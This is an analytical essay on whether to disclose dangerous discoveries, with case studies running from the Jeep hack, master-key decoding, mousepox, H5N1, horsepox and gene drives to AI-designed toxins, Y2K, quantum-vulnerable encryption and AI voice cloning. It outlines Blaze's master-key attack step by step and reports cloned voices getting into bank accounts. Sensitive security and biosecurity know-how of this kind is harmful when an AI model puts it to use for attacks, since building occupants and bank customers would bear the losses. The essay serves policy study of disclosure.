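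This demonstration had the best result of the three. Only Miller and Valasek had the capability, the remaining steps were hard even for experts, and an operator could block the attack centrally. The case suggests that a quiet notice may get a patch written without getting it installed. However, the demonstration put other drivers at risk because it took place in ordinary traffic, and a test on a closed track might have led to the recall just as quickly.

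### A weakness with no cheap fix

Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, wrote the master-key paper that Shevlane and Dafoe used as an example of a costly remedy. An attacker using his method may need little more than a tenant's key. A common lock has a row of pins, and each pin must rise to the right height before the lock will turn. In a building with a master key, some pins work at two heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. A tenant can copy his own key with one cut changed and try every other depth in that position. If the lock opens at a new depth, he has found the master key's depth for that cut. He then repeats this for the next position.

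With P positions and D possible depths, this takes at most P × (D − 1) attempts, while trying every key would take up to D^P. For five positions and seven depths, that is at most 30 attempts instead of up to 16,807. The tenant needs only his own key, his own door, a file and a few blank keys. He can work without anyone noticing.

AT&T sent the findings to police forces before *The New York Times* reported them in January 2003. Some locksmiths were furious, and others told Blaze that the trade already knew the trick. If so, building owners may have been the last to find out. An owner who wanted to keep the master key could still move valuables, add alarms or fit better locks to the most important doors, but could not make the building as safe as it had previously seemed.

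Nobody has shown that burglaries rose as a result, though a thief with a master key leaves few traces. On the break-even reasoning, Blaze's disclosure was much harder to justify than disclosing a software flaw that can be patched, because it gave a complete method to anyone with a key and a file while most buildings kept the same locks. The best argument for it was Hobbs's, that dishonest people already knew the method. It also let people who were about to buy new locks avoid the weak design.

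### What carries over to AI

Software disclosure works because somebody maintains the flawed program, can write a patch, and will be embarrassed if the deadline passes without one. An AI model's general ability to find flaws threatens every program that contains undiscovered ones. No single software change would remove that danger, and researchers cannot set a 90-day deadline for everyone who runs software. The model's developer can restrict its own product, but it cannot patch a hospital's old servers or stop a competitor from building a similar model.

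Defenders can reduce the general danger by using the same ability to find and repair particular flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is based on this idea. If defenders use an AI model to find a flaw before attackers do, they can report it to the maintainer in the usual way, and the resulting patch works as well as any other. But a model may find flaws far faster than people can fix them. Suppose a volunteer team receives 300 valid reports at once and can repair 20 a month. By a 90-day disclosure deadline, it will have fixed about 60. If those who reported the flaws enforce the deadline strictly, they will publish the other 240 without patches.

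This pressure began before the most capable models arrived. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes that have closed because of their backlogs, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. It also cites Verizon's finding that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Organisations that already have too many patches to install will gain little from a warning that many more are coming, unless it helps them get more staff or money.

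The measurements do not apply directly to bare warnings either, which further supports Shevlane and Dafoe's caution about the analogy. Nearly all the disclosures in these studies gave attackers technical details, and some included working code. A bare warning gives them neither, but it may also do less to hurry defenders. Arora and his co-authors found that software makers patched faster when the public learned of a flaw in their own product. A warning that AI can break into hospitals puts no such pressure on any particular hospital, and a manager who reads it can reasonably hope attackers will choose another one.

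## Biology: warnings where defences are slow

The closest equivalent to a software patch for a new virus is a vaccine or drug, which somebody has to invent, test on people, manufacture and deliver to each patient. In his testimony to the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Kevin Esvelt (2021), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days. But Americans outside the clinical trials could not get it until December 2020, eleven months later.

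Partial protection also does less against a contagious disease than against hackers. If each infected person would otherwise infect R others, an outbreak starts to shrink only when more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is about 67% for R = 3 and 83% for R = 6. At R = 3, raising immunity from 10% to 30% protects the people who got the vaccine but the outbreak keeps growing, while raising it from 60% to 70% stops the growth. A warning that gives defenders a few extra months may therefore still leave immunity far below the threshold.

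The break-even ratio is correspondingly low. If it takes ten years to protect half of the population, a year's extra notice justifies only about a 7% rise in attempted attacks. COVID-19 killed millions after starting in one place, which gives an idea of how much harm one additional attacker could do.

### What makes a finding dangerous

Most biosecurity rules control physical things, such as samples of dangerous germs. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argued that information has become the greater concern and that these rules handle it badly. For example, American policy on risky research applied only to work that used a listed organism and fell into one of seven categories. A dangerous finding could meet neither condition.

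Lewis and colleagues suggested treating an attack as a puzzle. A finding is most hazardous if it supplies the piece hardest to discover, and less hazardous if many other pieces are still missing. The danger can grow after publication, because a technique that only a few laboratories can afford today may soon be cheap. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when scientists cannot tell how dangerous a finding is, since underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it.

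Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Lewis and colleagues warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since many unskilled ones might never discover even an easy fact on their own. They also cite the older case of Japan, which started a biological weapons programme after Western governments renounced such weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, because it took this as a sign that the weapons were useful. Al-Qaeda later drew a similar conclusion and started a programme after hearing American officials worry about bioterrorism.

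Trying to suppress a finding late can be worse than either publishing it or keeping it secret from the start, because everyone learns from a public dispute over publication that the paper contains something dangerous.

### Mousepox, 2001

While looking for a way to control mouse populations, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Australia altered a mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. They reported this unwelcome result in 2001. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. If somebody brought smallpox back and altered it in a similar way, the vaccine might no longer protect people.

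The scientists published their findings in full. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. That is a reason to warn careful scientists about a possible accident, but it has little bearing on misuse. Some critics thought the paper could only endanger the public. Others, from the same institution, said that anyone could have predicted the result and that the experiment was unnecessary. If they were right, the paper was also less useful to skilled attackers than the headlines suggested.

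Experts credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox, and with prompting work on drugs. The FDA approved the first such drug in 2018, seventeen years after the paper. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 probably attracted more money for this work than the paper did.

The effect on policy is easier to trace. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies called for scientists to review risky experiments and for a national board to advise them, citing the mousepox work as a leading example. The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Nobody is known to have tried to apply the mousepox result to smallpox.

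Lewis and colleagues accept that a paper may be worth publishing as a warning, but they require a stronger case for this one because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation. The decision to publish looks doubtful by that standard. A private message to smallpox researchers and health agencies could have started the drug work, though it would not have reached every laboratory that might repeat the accident.

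### Bird flu and the board's reversal

The new board's hardest case came in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it often killed those it infected. By early 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 confirmed cases and 454 deaths since 2003, a fatality rate of 53%. Lewis and colleagues give 58%. The true rate is probably lower than either figure because doctors miss mild cases. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, got a similar result with a different experiment.

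Both men saw their results as a warning that the same thing might happen in nature. In December 2011 the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his research in public, and the dispute made it famous. In January 2012 the leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

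The board reversed itself in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence. The government had also found no workable way to share the details only with people who needed them. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

Health agencies already collected flu viruses from birds and patients, and the papers showed them which genetic changes to watch for. Lewis and colleagues count nature among the attackers when they describe the resulting dilemma. Publishing the details might help a terrorist, but withholding them would hamper the people watching for a natural pandemic. Nobody has shown that the papers led to an earlier response to any outbreak, and no known attacker has used them.

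The case led the American government to issue its first policy for overseeing such research, in the same month that the board reversed itself. In October 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, partly because of safety lapses at federal laboratories. It resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review for proposals. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial from December 2023, says that scientists never resolved the argument over this research and that COVID-19 revived it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind while officials wrote a new policy.

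These reviews happen mainly before an experiment, as Lewis and colleagues also recommend. In 2011 the board had only bad options, because it was judging two finished papers and one author was already speaking about the work at conferences.

### A toxin that turned out to be treatable

Scientists who withhold a finding can also be mistaken. In 2013 a team in California reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and said no existing antitoxin worked against it. The team asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment.

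As a result, few other laboratories could study the toxin or work on a treatment. When other scientists finally received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The danger was much smaller than reported, and the secrecy meant to protect the public had delayed this discovery.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider sharing might have done more good than harm in this case. The worst plausible outcome was a weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and making such a weapon would have taken considerable skill. A warning with no details is hard for anyone to check, though it may also be hard for attackers to use.

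### Horsepox, 2016 to 2018

A team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, the press reported it in July 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, which the company funding the work hoped to sell. The researchers also presented the experiment as useful proof that such a virus could be made.

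The synthesis of horsepox caused alarm because the virus is related to smallpox, though horsepox itself does not threaten people. Journalists explained the connection to millions of readers, and Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, thought this coverage was the real hazard. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew that such a virus could be synthesized, because other teams had built much larger genomes. Most other people did not know this and would not have worked it out from the papers on those genomes.

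*Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* rejects the idea that proving a danger can justify creating it. Scientists could defend almost any risky experiment that way. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) similarly advises people who find gaps in the screening of DNA orders to describe the problem in theory and take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard. This is nearly the opposite of what worked for Miller and Valasek's Jeep, because a biological demonstration gives attackers the same proof, but defenders can do much less with it.

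Esvelt thought that colleagues who heard of the plan early could have suggested a safer one, such as testing the vaccine and publishing the results without saying how the team had obtained the virus. He wanted scientists who planned to build viruses that can infect mammals to first submit their plans to a confidential review by experts from several fields.

The most useful defence in this case was screening orders for synthetic DNA. Most large suppliers already did this voluntarily, but the practice had gaps. Esvelt hoped the horsepox affair would lead to universal screening, and suggested that governments spend about $500 million a year on subsidies to make screened DNA cheaper than unscreened DNA. Five years later, in October 2023, the US government published broader but still voluntary guidance for suppliers. The pandemic and new worries about AI had intervened, so it is hard to say how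 much horsepox contributed. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to copy the work to make smallpox.

### Gene drives, announced before anyone built one

Esvelt had already faced a similar choice. In 2013 he realised that CRISPR, a new gene-editing tool, could probably make a practical gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild species. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can spread even if it slightly harms the animals that carry it.

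Suppose that 1% of a population carries a perfect, harmless gene drive and that animals mate at random. An offspring lacks the drive only if neither parent carries it, so the share without it falls to 0.99² after one generation and to 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ after n generations. About 72% carry the drive after seven generations and more than 99% after nine. Nine generations may take less than a year in some insects and more than two centuries in humans.

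Such a tool might end malaria by changing or eliminating the mosquitoes that carry it. It might also wipe out a species that an ecosystem depends on, or make an insect better at spreading disease. Because animals cross borders, one laboratory's mistake could affect several countries.

### Why Esvelt spoke, and what he proposed

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt wrote that he kept quiet about gene drives until he was confident that the technology favoured defence. A gene drive spreads slowly, anyone who sequences an animal's DNA can recognise it, and a second drive can overwrite it. He and his colleagues then consulted environmental organisations and specialists in many fields before publishing.

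Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues (2014) set out the idea in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, before anyone had built such a drive. A companion article in *Science* discussed regulation. The researchers had several reasons for publishing early. The biologist Austin Burt had described the principle in 2003, and many laboratories now had CRISPR, so somebody was almost certain to try it in mosquitoes. Hardly anyone had studied how drives might affect other species, and some published designs could have caused an extinction. The researchers also thought that people whose environment might change deserved a say before scientists committed themselves.

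Along with the warning, the paper recommended that laboratories work where an escaped animal could not find a mate, or separate the parts of the gene drive so that it could not spread in the wild. It also recommended that anyone building a drive able to spread build another at the same time to reverse it. But reversing the genetic change, the paper said, would not necessarily undo the ecological damage done in the meantime.

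### What followed the announcement

The safeguards arrived quickly. Esvelt and his colleagues tested a gene drive in yeast and confirmed that a second drive could overwrite it. He later wrote that they reported the first drive only because the second had reversed it. In March 2015, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier in San Diego announced a genetic change that spread itself through laboratory fruit flies. That August, more than twenty researchers, including Bier, Burt and Esvelt, jointly recommended precautions for all such experiments.

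Governments and scientific bodies also took up gene drives. In 2016 the US National Academies concluded that they were not ready for release but that research should continue. The following year the research agency DARPA began funding research on ways to control and reverse them. In 2018 the member countries of the UN's biodiversity convention agreed that anyone considering a release should first assess its risks and, where appropriate, seek the consent of local communities.

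The 2014 paper deserves some of the credit for this, because the people who wrote it also helped draft the laboratory precautions, which repeat its main recommendations. The fruit-fly result also suggests that silence would have gained very little time, since others made a self-spreading genetic change within eight months of the announcement. Without the announcement, they might have done so before anyone had agreed on how to contain one.

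Besides precautions, Kevin Esvelt wanted gene drive researchers to publish their plans before starting work, and to show other scientists that this was practical. In a 2017 talk, he, George Church and Nathan Labenz argued that the existing system punishes scientists who share ideas early, since a rival may use them. That obstacle remained. MIT Technology Review described the field as competitive and expensive, and reported that not all researchers saw why they should join Esvelt's plan. One project, Target Malaria, had by then received more than $40 million from the Gates Foundation and hoped to release its mosquitoes in Africa by 2029.

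The 2014 paper also had the unforeseen effect of attracting well-meaning users, who can do damage too. It suggested using gene drives against invasive species such as rats, and some conservationists became interested. By late 2017 Esvelt publicly regretted having promoted self-spreading drives for that purpose. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, then reported that even the least effective drives would probably spread widely if they escaped. Other researchers had thought that natural resistance would stop them.

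Some people think the caution went too far. *The offense-defense balance of gene drives*, a post on LessWrong, calls the risks real but not catastrophic, and argues for moving as fast as possible because malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. If early publicity delayed a successful malaria drive by even one year, a huge number of lives would be lost. But the publicity may equally have prevented a delay, because a careless release could have turned governments against the whole field. Public trust has proved fragile even without such a release. In 2025 the government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria to stop work there, although the mosquitoes it had released did not carry a gene drive.

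There are no known attempts to misuse gene drives. This is only weak evidence that announcing the technology was wise, because gene drives take many generations to work and leave clear traces, which would make them poor weapons for most purposes.

### When Esvelt would keep quiet

Esvelt does not think scientists should treat every danger as he treated gene drives. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* he proposed a rule for discoveries that could spread by themselves worldwide.

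| State of the defences | Example | What the discoverer should do |
|---|---|---|
| People can already detect and counter it | Gene drives | Disclose, once confident that this is true |
| A countermeasure looks possible but does not exist | A germ that spreads more slowly than HIV, so that a vaccine could overtake it | Say nothing in public and develop the countermeasure privately |
| Nobody could make and distribute a countermeasure in time | A fast-spreading pandemic agent | Never disclose, and look for a safer way to achieve the original research goal |

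The last piece of advice is clever because other scientists who have a safer way to get what they want are less likely to find the dangerous one by accident.

Esvelt compared his rule for threats that lack countermeasures with good practice in computer security, where he wrote that nobody should publish a threat until a patch is ready. But most software researchers publish when their disclosure deadline passes, whether or not there is a patch. A biologist who keeps a danger secret can't use a deadline to hurry anyone, and the secrecy may leave few people able to work on a remedy, as with the botulinum toxin.

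The rule also relies on one person's judgement. Esvelt had to decide alone whether gene drives favoured defence, and someone less careful, or more eager to publish, might have decided wrongly. His proposal for confidential review would reduce this risk by letting several people judge a plan before the experiment, when it is still possible to drop it.

### The argument over pandemic viruses

Esvelt mainly criticised research that tries to identify which animal viruses could cause a pandemic. Its supporters hope to prepare vaccines early and keep people away from infected animals. Esvelt told Congress that publishing a list of such viruses would do little to help vaccine development. He argued that scientists can now design a vaccine in days, but cannot finish testing it until people are catching the disease, unless they deliberately infect volunteers. Meanwhile, thousands of trained people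 might be able to make a virus once somebody had shown that it could cause a pandemic. As of 2022, he said, nobody had publicly identified a credible candidate.

He guessed that any given identified virus would have at least a 1% chance each year of being deliberately released. He also thought that nature contains over a hundred times as many such viruses as there are severe pandemics in a century, so a particular one has less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. At 1% a year, identifying a virus would lead to one expected release over a century and prevent fewer than 0.01 natural pandemics. He concluded that identifying a virus would kill a hundred times as many people as it might save.

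The ratio depends almost entirely on the figure of 1% a year. Esvelt called it conservative, but he based it on a handful of past killers with scientific training rather than a count of attempts. If the true figure were 0.01%, the expected deaths on each side would be about equal. His case still has some margin because he assumed, in his opponents' favour, that identifying a virus would completely prevent it from infecting people naturally.

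Esvelt gave three answers to the usual objection that hostile groups will find these viruses anyway. First, terrorists and small states mostly lack the scientific ability, given that leading researchers had spent more than $100 million without finding a convincing candidate. Second, powerful countries have the ability but little reason to use it, because a pandemic would kill their own people. Third, if someone eventually succeeded, the delay would have given others time to build defences. He admitted in 2022 that the Soviet Union was an exception to the second point, since it ran a huge biological weapons programme against its own interests. The claim about terrorists and small states may also become weaker if AI models start to supply the missing expertise, as several developers have warned.

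Esvelt has nevertheless warned the public loudly and often. He testified before Congress, and an opinion article of his carried the headline *Manipulating viruses and risking pandemics is too dangerous. It's time to stop*. These warnings carry an attention hazard, but he evidently thinks they are worth it, and his choice of defences helps explain why. He wants better protective masks for essential workers, lamps that kill germs in the air, and routine genetic sequencing to spot new outbreaks. These work against germs that nobody has named. Officials can fund them knowing only that the danger exists, so a general warning gives defenders nearly everything they need. Naming a particular virus would help attackers far more than a general warning would, and add little to these defences.

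### Poisons from a drug-discovery program

In 2022 a similar warning came from chemistry, this time involving AI. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. For the talk, Urbina and Ekins had the company's software look for poisons. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

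They and two co-authors published an account to alert other chemists, who they thought had given misuse little thought. They withheld operational details, and nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that the exercise therefore proved only how easily someone could redirect such a program. It remains unknown whether the new molecules would have been so toxic.

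The paper disclosed little beyond the warning itself. A chemist with similar software could probably have guessed the method, but anyone wanting a weapon would still have had to make and deliver the substance. Terrorists who could do that could already use known poisons, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Tokyo. The paper therefore probably gave attackers little help.

The benefit to defenders is harder to establish. The paper received wide press coverage and became a standard example in discussions of AI and weapons. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told officials to examine whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper may have helped get chemical weapons included, but governments had feared them for a century, and by then ChatGPT had made language models the main worry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In chemistry,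 *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) explores whether withholding certain data could make predictive software harder to misuse. The earlier warning may have contributed to that research, but its link to any binding rule is speculative.

### How much the lack of attacks proves

Historians can trace a fairly clear path from the mousepox paper to the advisory board, and from the bird flu papers to the reviews of later research, because committees explain their policy changes in writing. But a new rule does not necessarily make the public safer, and there is no comparable record of what attackers did after these warnings.

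No known attacker has used any of the discoveries described here. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because large biological attacks are so rare that there might have been none even if the publications had raised the risk. If they had doubled the chance of a major attack from 0.5% to 1% a year, the chance of having none in the 25 years since 2001 would have fallen only from 88% to 78%. Someone who started with even odds that the publications had doubled the risk or left it unchanged should, after 25 years without an attack, still put the chance that they had doubled it at 47%.

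Failed attempts would be more informative, but few of them become public, as al-Qaeda's did.

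## Whether those who are warned act

A company, hospital or government can hear a warning, believe it and still do nothing. Responses to the following four warnings differed widely. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers would misread the year 2000. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects the internet. American officials rehearsed their response to epidemics for almost twenty years before COVID-19. In 2024, OpenAI warned banks that AI could copy a customer's voice.

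The differences may depend on whether the work has a fixed deadline, whether a remedy is known, whether somebody identifiable is responsible for applying it, and whether the people who pay for it are the ones who would suffer without it. Y2K and natural pandemics involve no attacker, so they provide evidence about how defenders behave, but not about attention hazard.

### Y2K, a deadline nobody could move

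To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program that worked out ages by subtraction would calculate the age of somebody born in 1965 as minus 65. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, published a warning about this in 1971, with little effect. Programmers could expand each year to four digits, or have the program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029. Either fix was simple in principle, but it was hard to find every date in millions of lines of old code and test the repairs.

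Managers began to take notice of the Year 2000 computer problem after Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade paper *Computerworld* in 1993. Most of the spending came in the last few years of the decade, so organisations used about five of the almost thirty years they could have had to prepare.

Organisations warned about the Y2K computer bug worked hard to fix it, partly because others were checking their progress. Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman, graded federal agencies from A to F. The Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose how ready they were. In 1998 President Clinton appointed John Koskinen to coordinate the national effort, and Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits if they shared information about Y2K in good faith. National coordinators from more than 100 countries met at the United Nations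 that December, and a small centre paid for largely by the World Bank helped them exchange advice.

The US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent more than $8 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, but these were rough guesses.

### What the quiet New Year proved

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Pentagon could not process some spy-satellite images for several hours. In Sheffield, nobody noticed for months that a hospital computer was miscalculating the ages of pregnant women and had given more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

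Koskinen and his colleagues credited the repairs. Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had started late and spent much less but had no serious trouble. Three of Russia's neighbours had none either, though the US State Department had been worried enough about all four countries to offer embassy staff an early flight home. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money had been wasted and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. He noted that small businesses and schools in rich countries had often done this without disaster.

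The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because the makers of popular software sent the same repairs everywhere. Suppose a rich country has 1,000 serious date faults. International software companies repair 700 of them and the country pays to have another 290 repaired, which leaves ten. A poorer country with a tenth as many computers has 100 faults. The same companies repair 70 and the country repairs ten, which leaves 20. Both countries have few problems at New Year, but the rich one would have had 300 faults left if it had not spent the money.

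Small businesses are better evidence for the sceptics, since they ran similar software in the same countries. But they also received the manufacturers' repairs, and a shop, unlike a bank, can write out receipts by hand for a day. Programmers had also found real faults in bank, payroll and utility systems when they set test clocks forward. Repairing those central systems was probably worth it, while some of the later spending, such as hunting for date faults in the chips inside ordinary equipment, probably was not. Companies also used the deadline to buy new systems they would soon have needed anyway, so part of the spending was not really a cost of Y2K.

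The warning clearly produced action, whatever the money achieved. Bemer had identified the remedy in his warning, and the organisations that owned the programs were as responsible for them in 1971 as in 1998. The main change was that the year 2000 had come close enough for managers to expect to still be in their jobs when it arrived.

### Quantum computing, where the remedy took thirty years

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could reverse them quickly. At the time, nobody had such a computer or could say when one would exist.

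Those who were warned also had nothing to switch to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and accepted 69 proposals for its first round. It needed years to test them because flaws could surface late. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived to a late round, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published the first three replacement standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result.

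Adoption has since been uneven. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic from human users now had encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Users didn't have to do anything, because a few browser makers had switched it on in their browsers and Cloudflare had switched it on in its servers. The digital signatures that prove a website's identity had hardly begun to change, because browsers, websites and the companies that issue certificates have to change together. The White House estimated in 2024 that converting civilian federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035.

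Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test of whether an organisation is late. Let x be the number of years for which its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and z the number of years until someone has a capable quantum computer. It is already late if

x + y > z.

The secrecy period, x, matters because a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a capable quantum computer exists. In 2026, a hospital might need six years to change its systems and want patient records to stay secret for 20. If a capable computer appears in 2035, z is nine years, and the hospital is 17 years late. A payment company that also needs six years, but only has to stop forged signatures, has an x of about zero and three years to spare.

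The estimate of z may be shrinking. In March 2026 Google researchers calculated that breaking the encryption behind Bitcoin and Ethereum might take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, according to TechRepublic's *Google Warns Quantum Computers Could Crack Crypto Sooner Than Expected* (2026). Earlier estimates had been in the millions. Google let outsiders verify the claim without revealing the attack's details. Bloomberg Law's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) noted that Google's best processors have just over 100 qubits and that the researchers did not suggest a large enough machine exists. But Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation thought there was now a meaningful chance of one by 2032, which would leave the payment company no spare time.

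Google has set a 2029 deadline for converting its own systems, and the US National Security Agency has targets around 2030. Organisations chose these dates and can postpone them, which nobody could do with the year 2000. The two cryptocurrencies also show why it matters to have someone in charge. TechRepublic reports that Ethereum's developers have been researching a replacement for years, while Bitcoin's have only recently started to discuss proposals. No company owns Bitcoin or can order its users to upgrade. Some old wallets have already exposed the public keys that an attacker would need, and if their owners are dead or have lost their passwords, nobody can move the money to safety.

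### Pandemic exercises

In June 2001, former American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise simulating a terrorist release of smallpox in three states. Former Senator Sam Nunn played the president. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine and soon ran short. Governors argued with the federal government over who was in charge, and the simulated outbreak reached 16,000 cases in 25 states. The organisers had assumed that each patient would infect ten others in the early stages, a rate many epidemiologists thought far too high.

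Within a few years of the Dark Winter exercise, the government had bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The exercise may have helped, but the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters followed within four months and would probably have prompted the purchase by themselves. Preparation also depended on health workers agreeing to be vaccinated. In 2003 the government asked about half a million of them, and only about 40,000 agreed. The vaccine carried a small risk of serious side effects and protected against a disease that had been eradicated.

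Crimson Contagion, an exercise the US health department ran from January to August 2019, came much closer to the Covid-19 pandemic that followed. Officials from 12 states and many federal agencies responded to an imaginary flu that tourists had brought home from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion about which agency was in charge, too little money, and a shortage of masks and other equipment that American factories could not produce quickly enough. All three problems occurred again in the spring of 2020.

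That report came too late to change much, since the first COVID-19 cases appeared about two months later. But officials already knew most of what was in it. The national stockpile had handed out most of its N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic, and nobody had replaced them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought might be needed in a severe year. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that almost half of the stockpile's budget in most years had gone to an anthrax vaccine made by a single company. That company lobbied hard for the contracts and had far more influence than mask manufacturers.

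Britain had a similar experience. Exercise Cygnus showed in 2016 that the country could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. The official COVID-19 inquiry later heard that the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020, partly because it had moved staff to planning for a disorderly exit from the European Union, an event that, unlike a pandemic, had a set date.

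Governments had acted on some of the warnings. After a bird flu scare in 2005, Congress paid for vaccine factories and for an agency to develop medical countermeasures. The agency later helped finance the COVID-19 vaccines. These were large purchases that one agency could manage. Replacing masks every few years, or settling who would be in charge, needed steady attention from people who would get no credit if no pandemic came.

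South Korea prepared better for testing because it had experience with an earlier outbreak. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS, another coronavirus disease, to Seoul, and 38 people died. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. In late January 2020, officials called in medical test makers and approved the first COVID-19 test about a week later. The outbreak in its own hospitals seems to have influenced the South Korean government more than any simulated outbreak influenced the American or British governments.

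### OpenAI's warning about voices

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. The program needed only 15 seconds of someone's speech to produce new sentences in that person's voice, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). The company began showing it privately to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the program publicly but gave access only to a small group of partners.

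In the announcement, OpenAI encouraged the "phasing out" of voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information (quoted in Mitchell, 2024, *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*). Banks had introduced this system so that customers could identify themselves by phone without a password. Software stores the pitch, rhythm and other features of a customer's speech as a voiceprint and compares each later caller with it. In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, published in June 2024, OpenAI wrote that the preview "aimed to raise awareness" and put ending such checks first among its goals.

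By early 2024, banks had good reason to know that cloned voices could be used for fraud. In February 2023, a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a recording made by a free AI tool, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). A Guardian journalist then used four minutes of audio to get into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports. In May 2023, Sherrod Brown, chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, demanded answers from six large banks about voice fraud (Biometric Update, *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*). In February 2024, the bankers' trade magazine, ABA Banking Journal, warned that one minute of speech was enough to make a convincing copy of a voice.

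Attackers did not need OpenAI's tool either. In 2023 a start-up named Coqui had released XTTS, a freely downloadable model advertised as able to copy a voice from a six-second clip. In early 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful way to check that the person being copied had consented. The adaptation buffer was therefore over before OpenAI spoke. Its warning probably gave criminals few ideas they had not already got from newspapers, but it also gave banks no head start. The warning could still add authority, because a leading developer was now telling banks that the problem would get worse.

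### What the banks did

Some institutions moved toward voice authentication despite OpenAI's advice against it. About two months after the announcement, Bank of Ireland said it would introduce voice checks in a phone-system upgrade costing more than €34 million, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in July 2024 that a growing number of financial institutions were asking customers for voice samples. ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication and so has a commercial interest in its use, called OpenAI's advice misguided in *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024).

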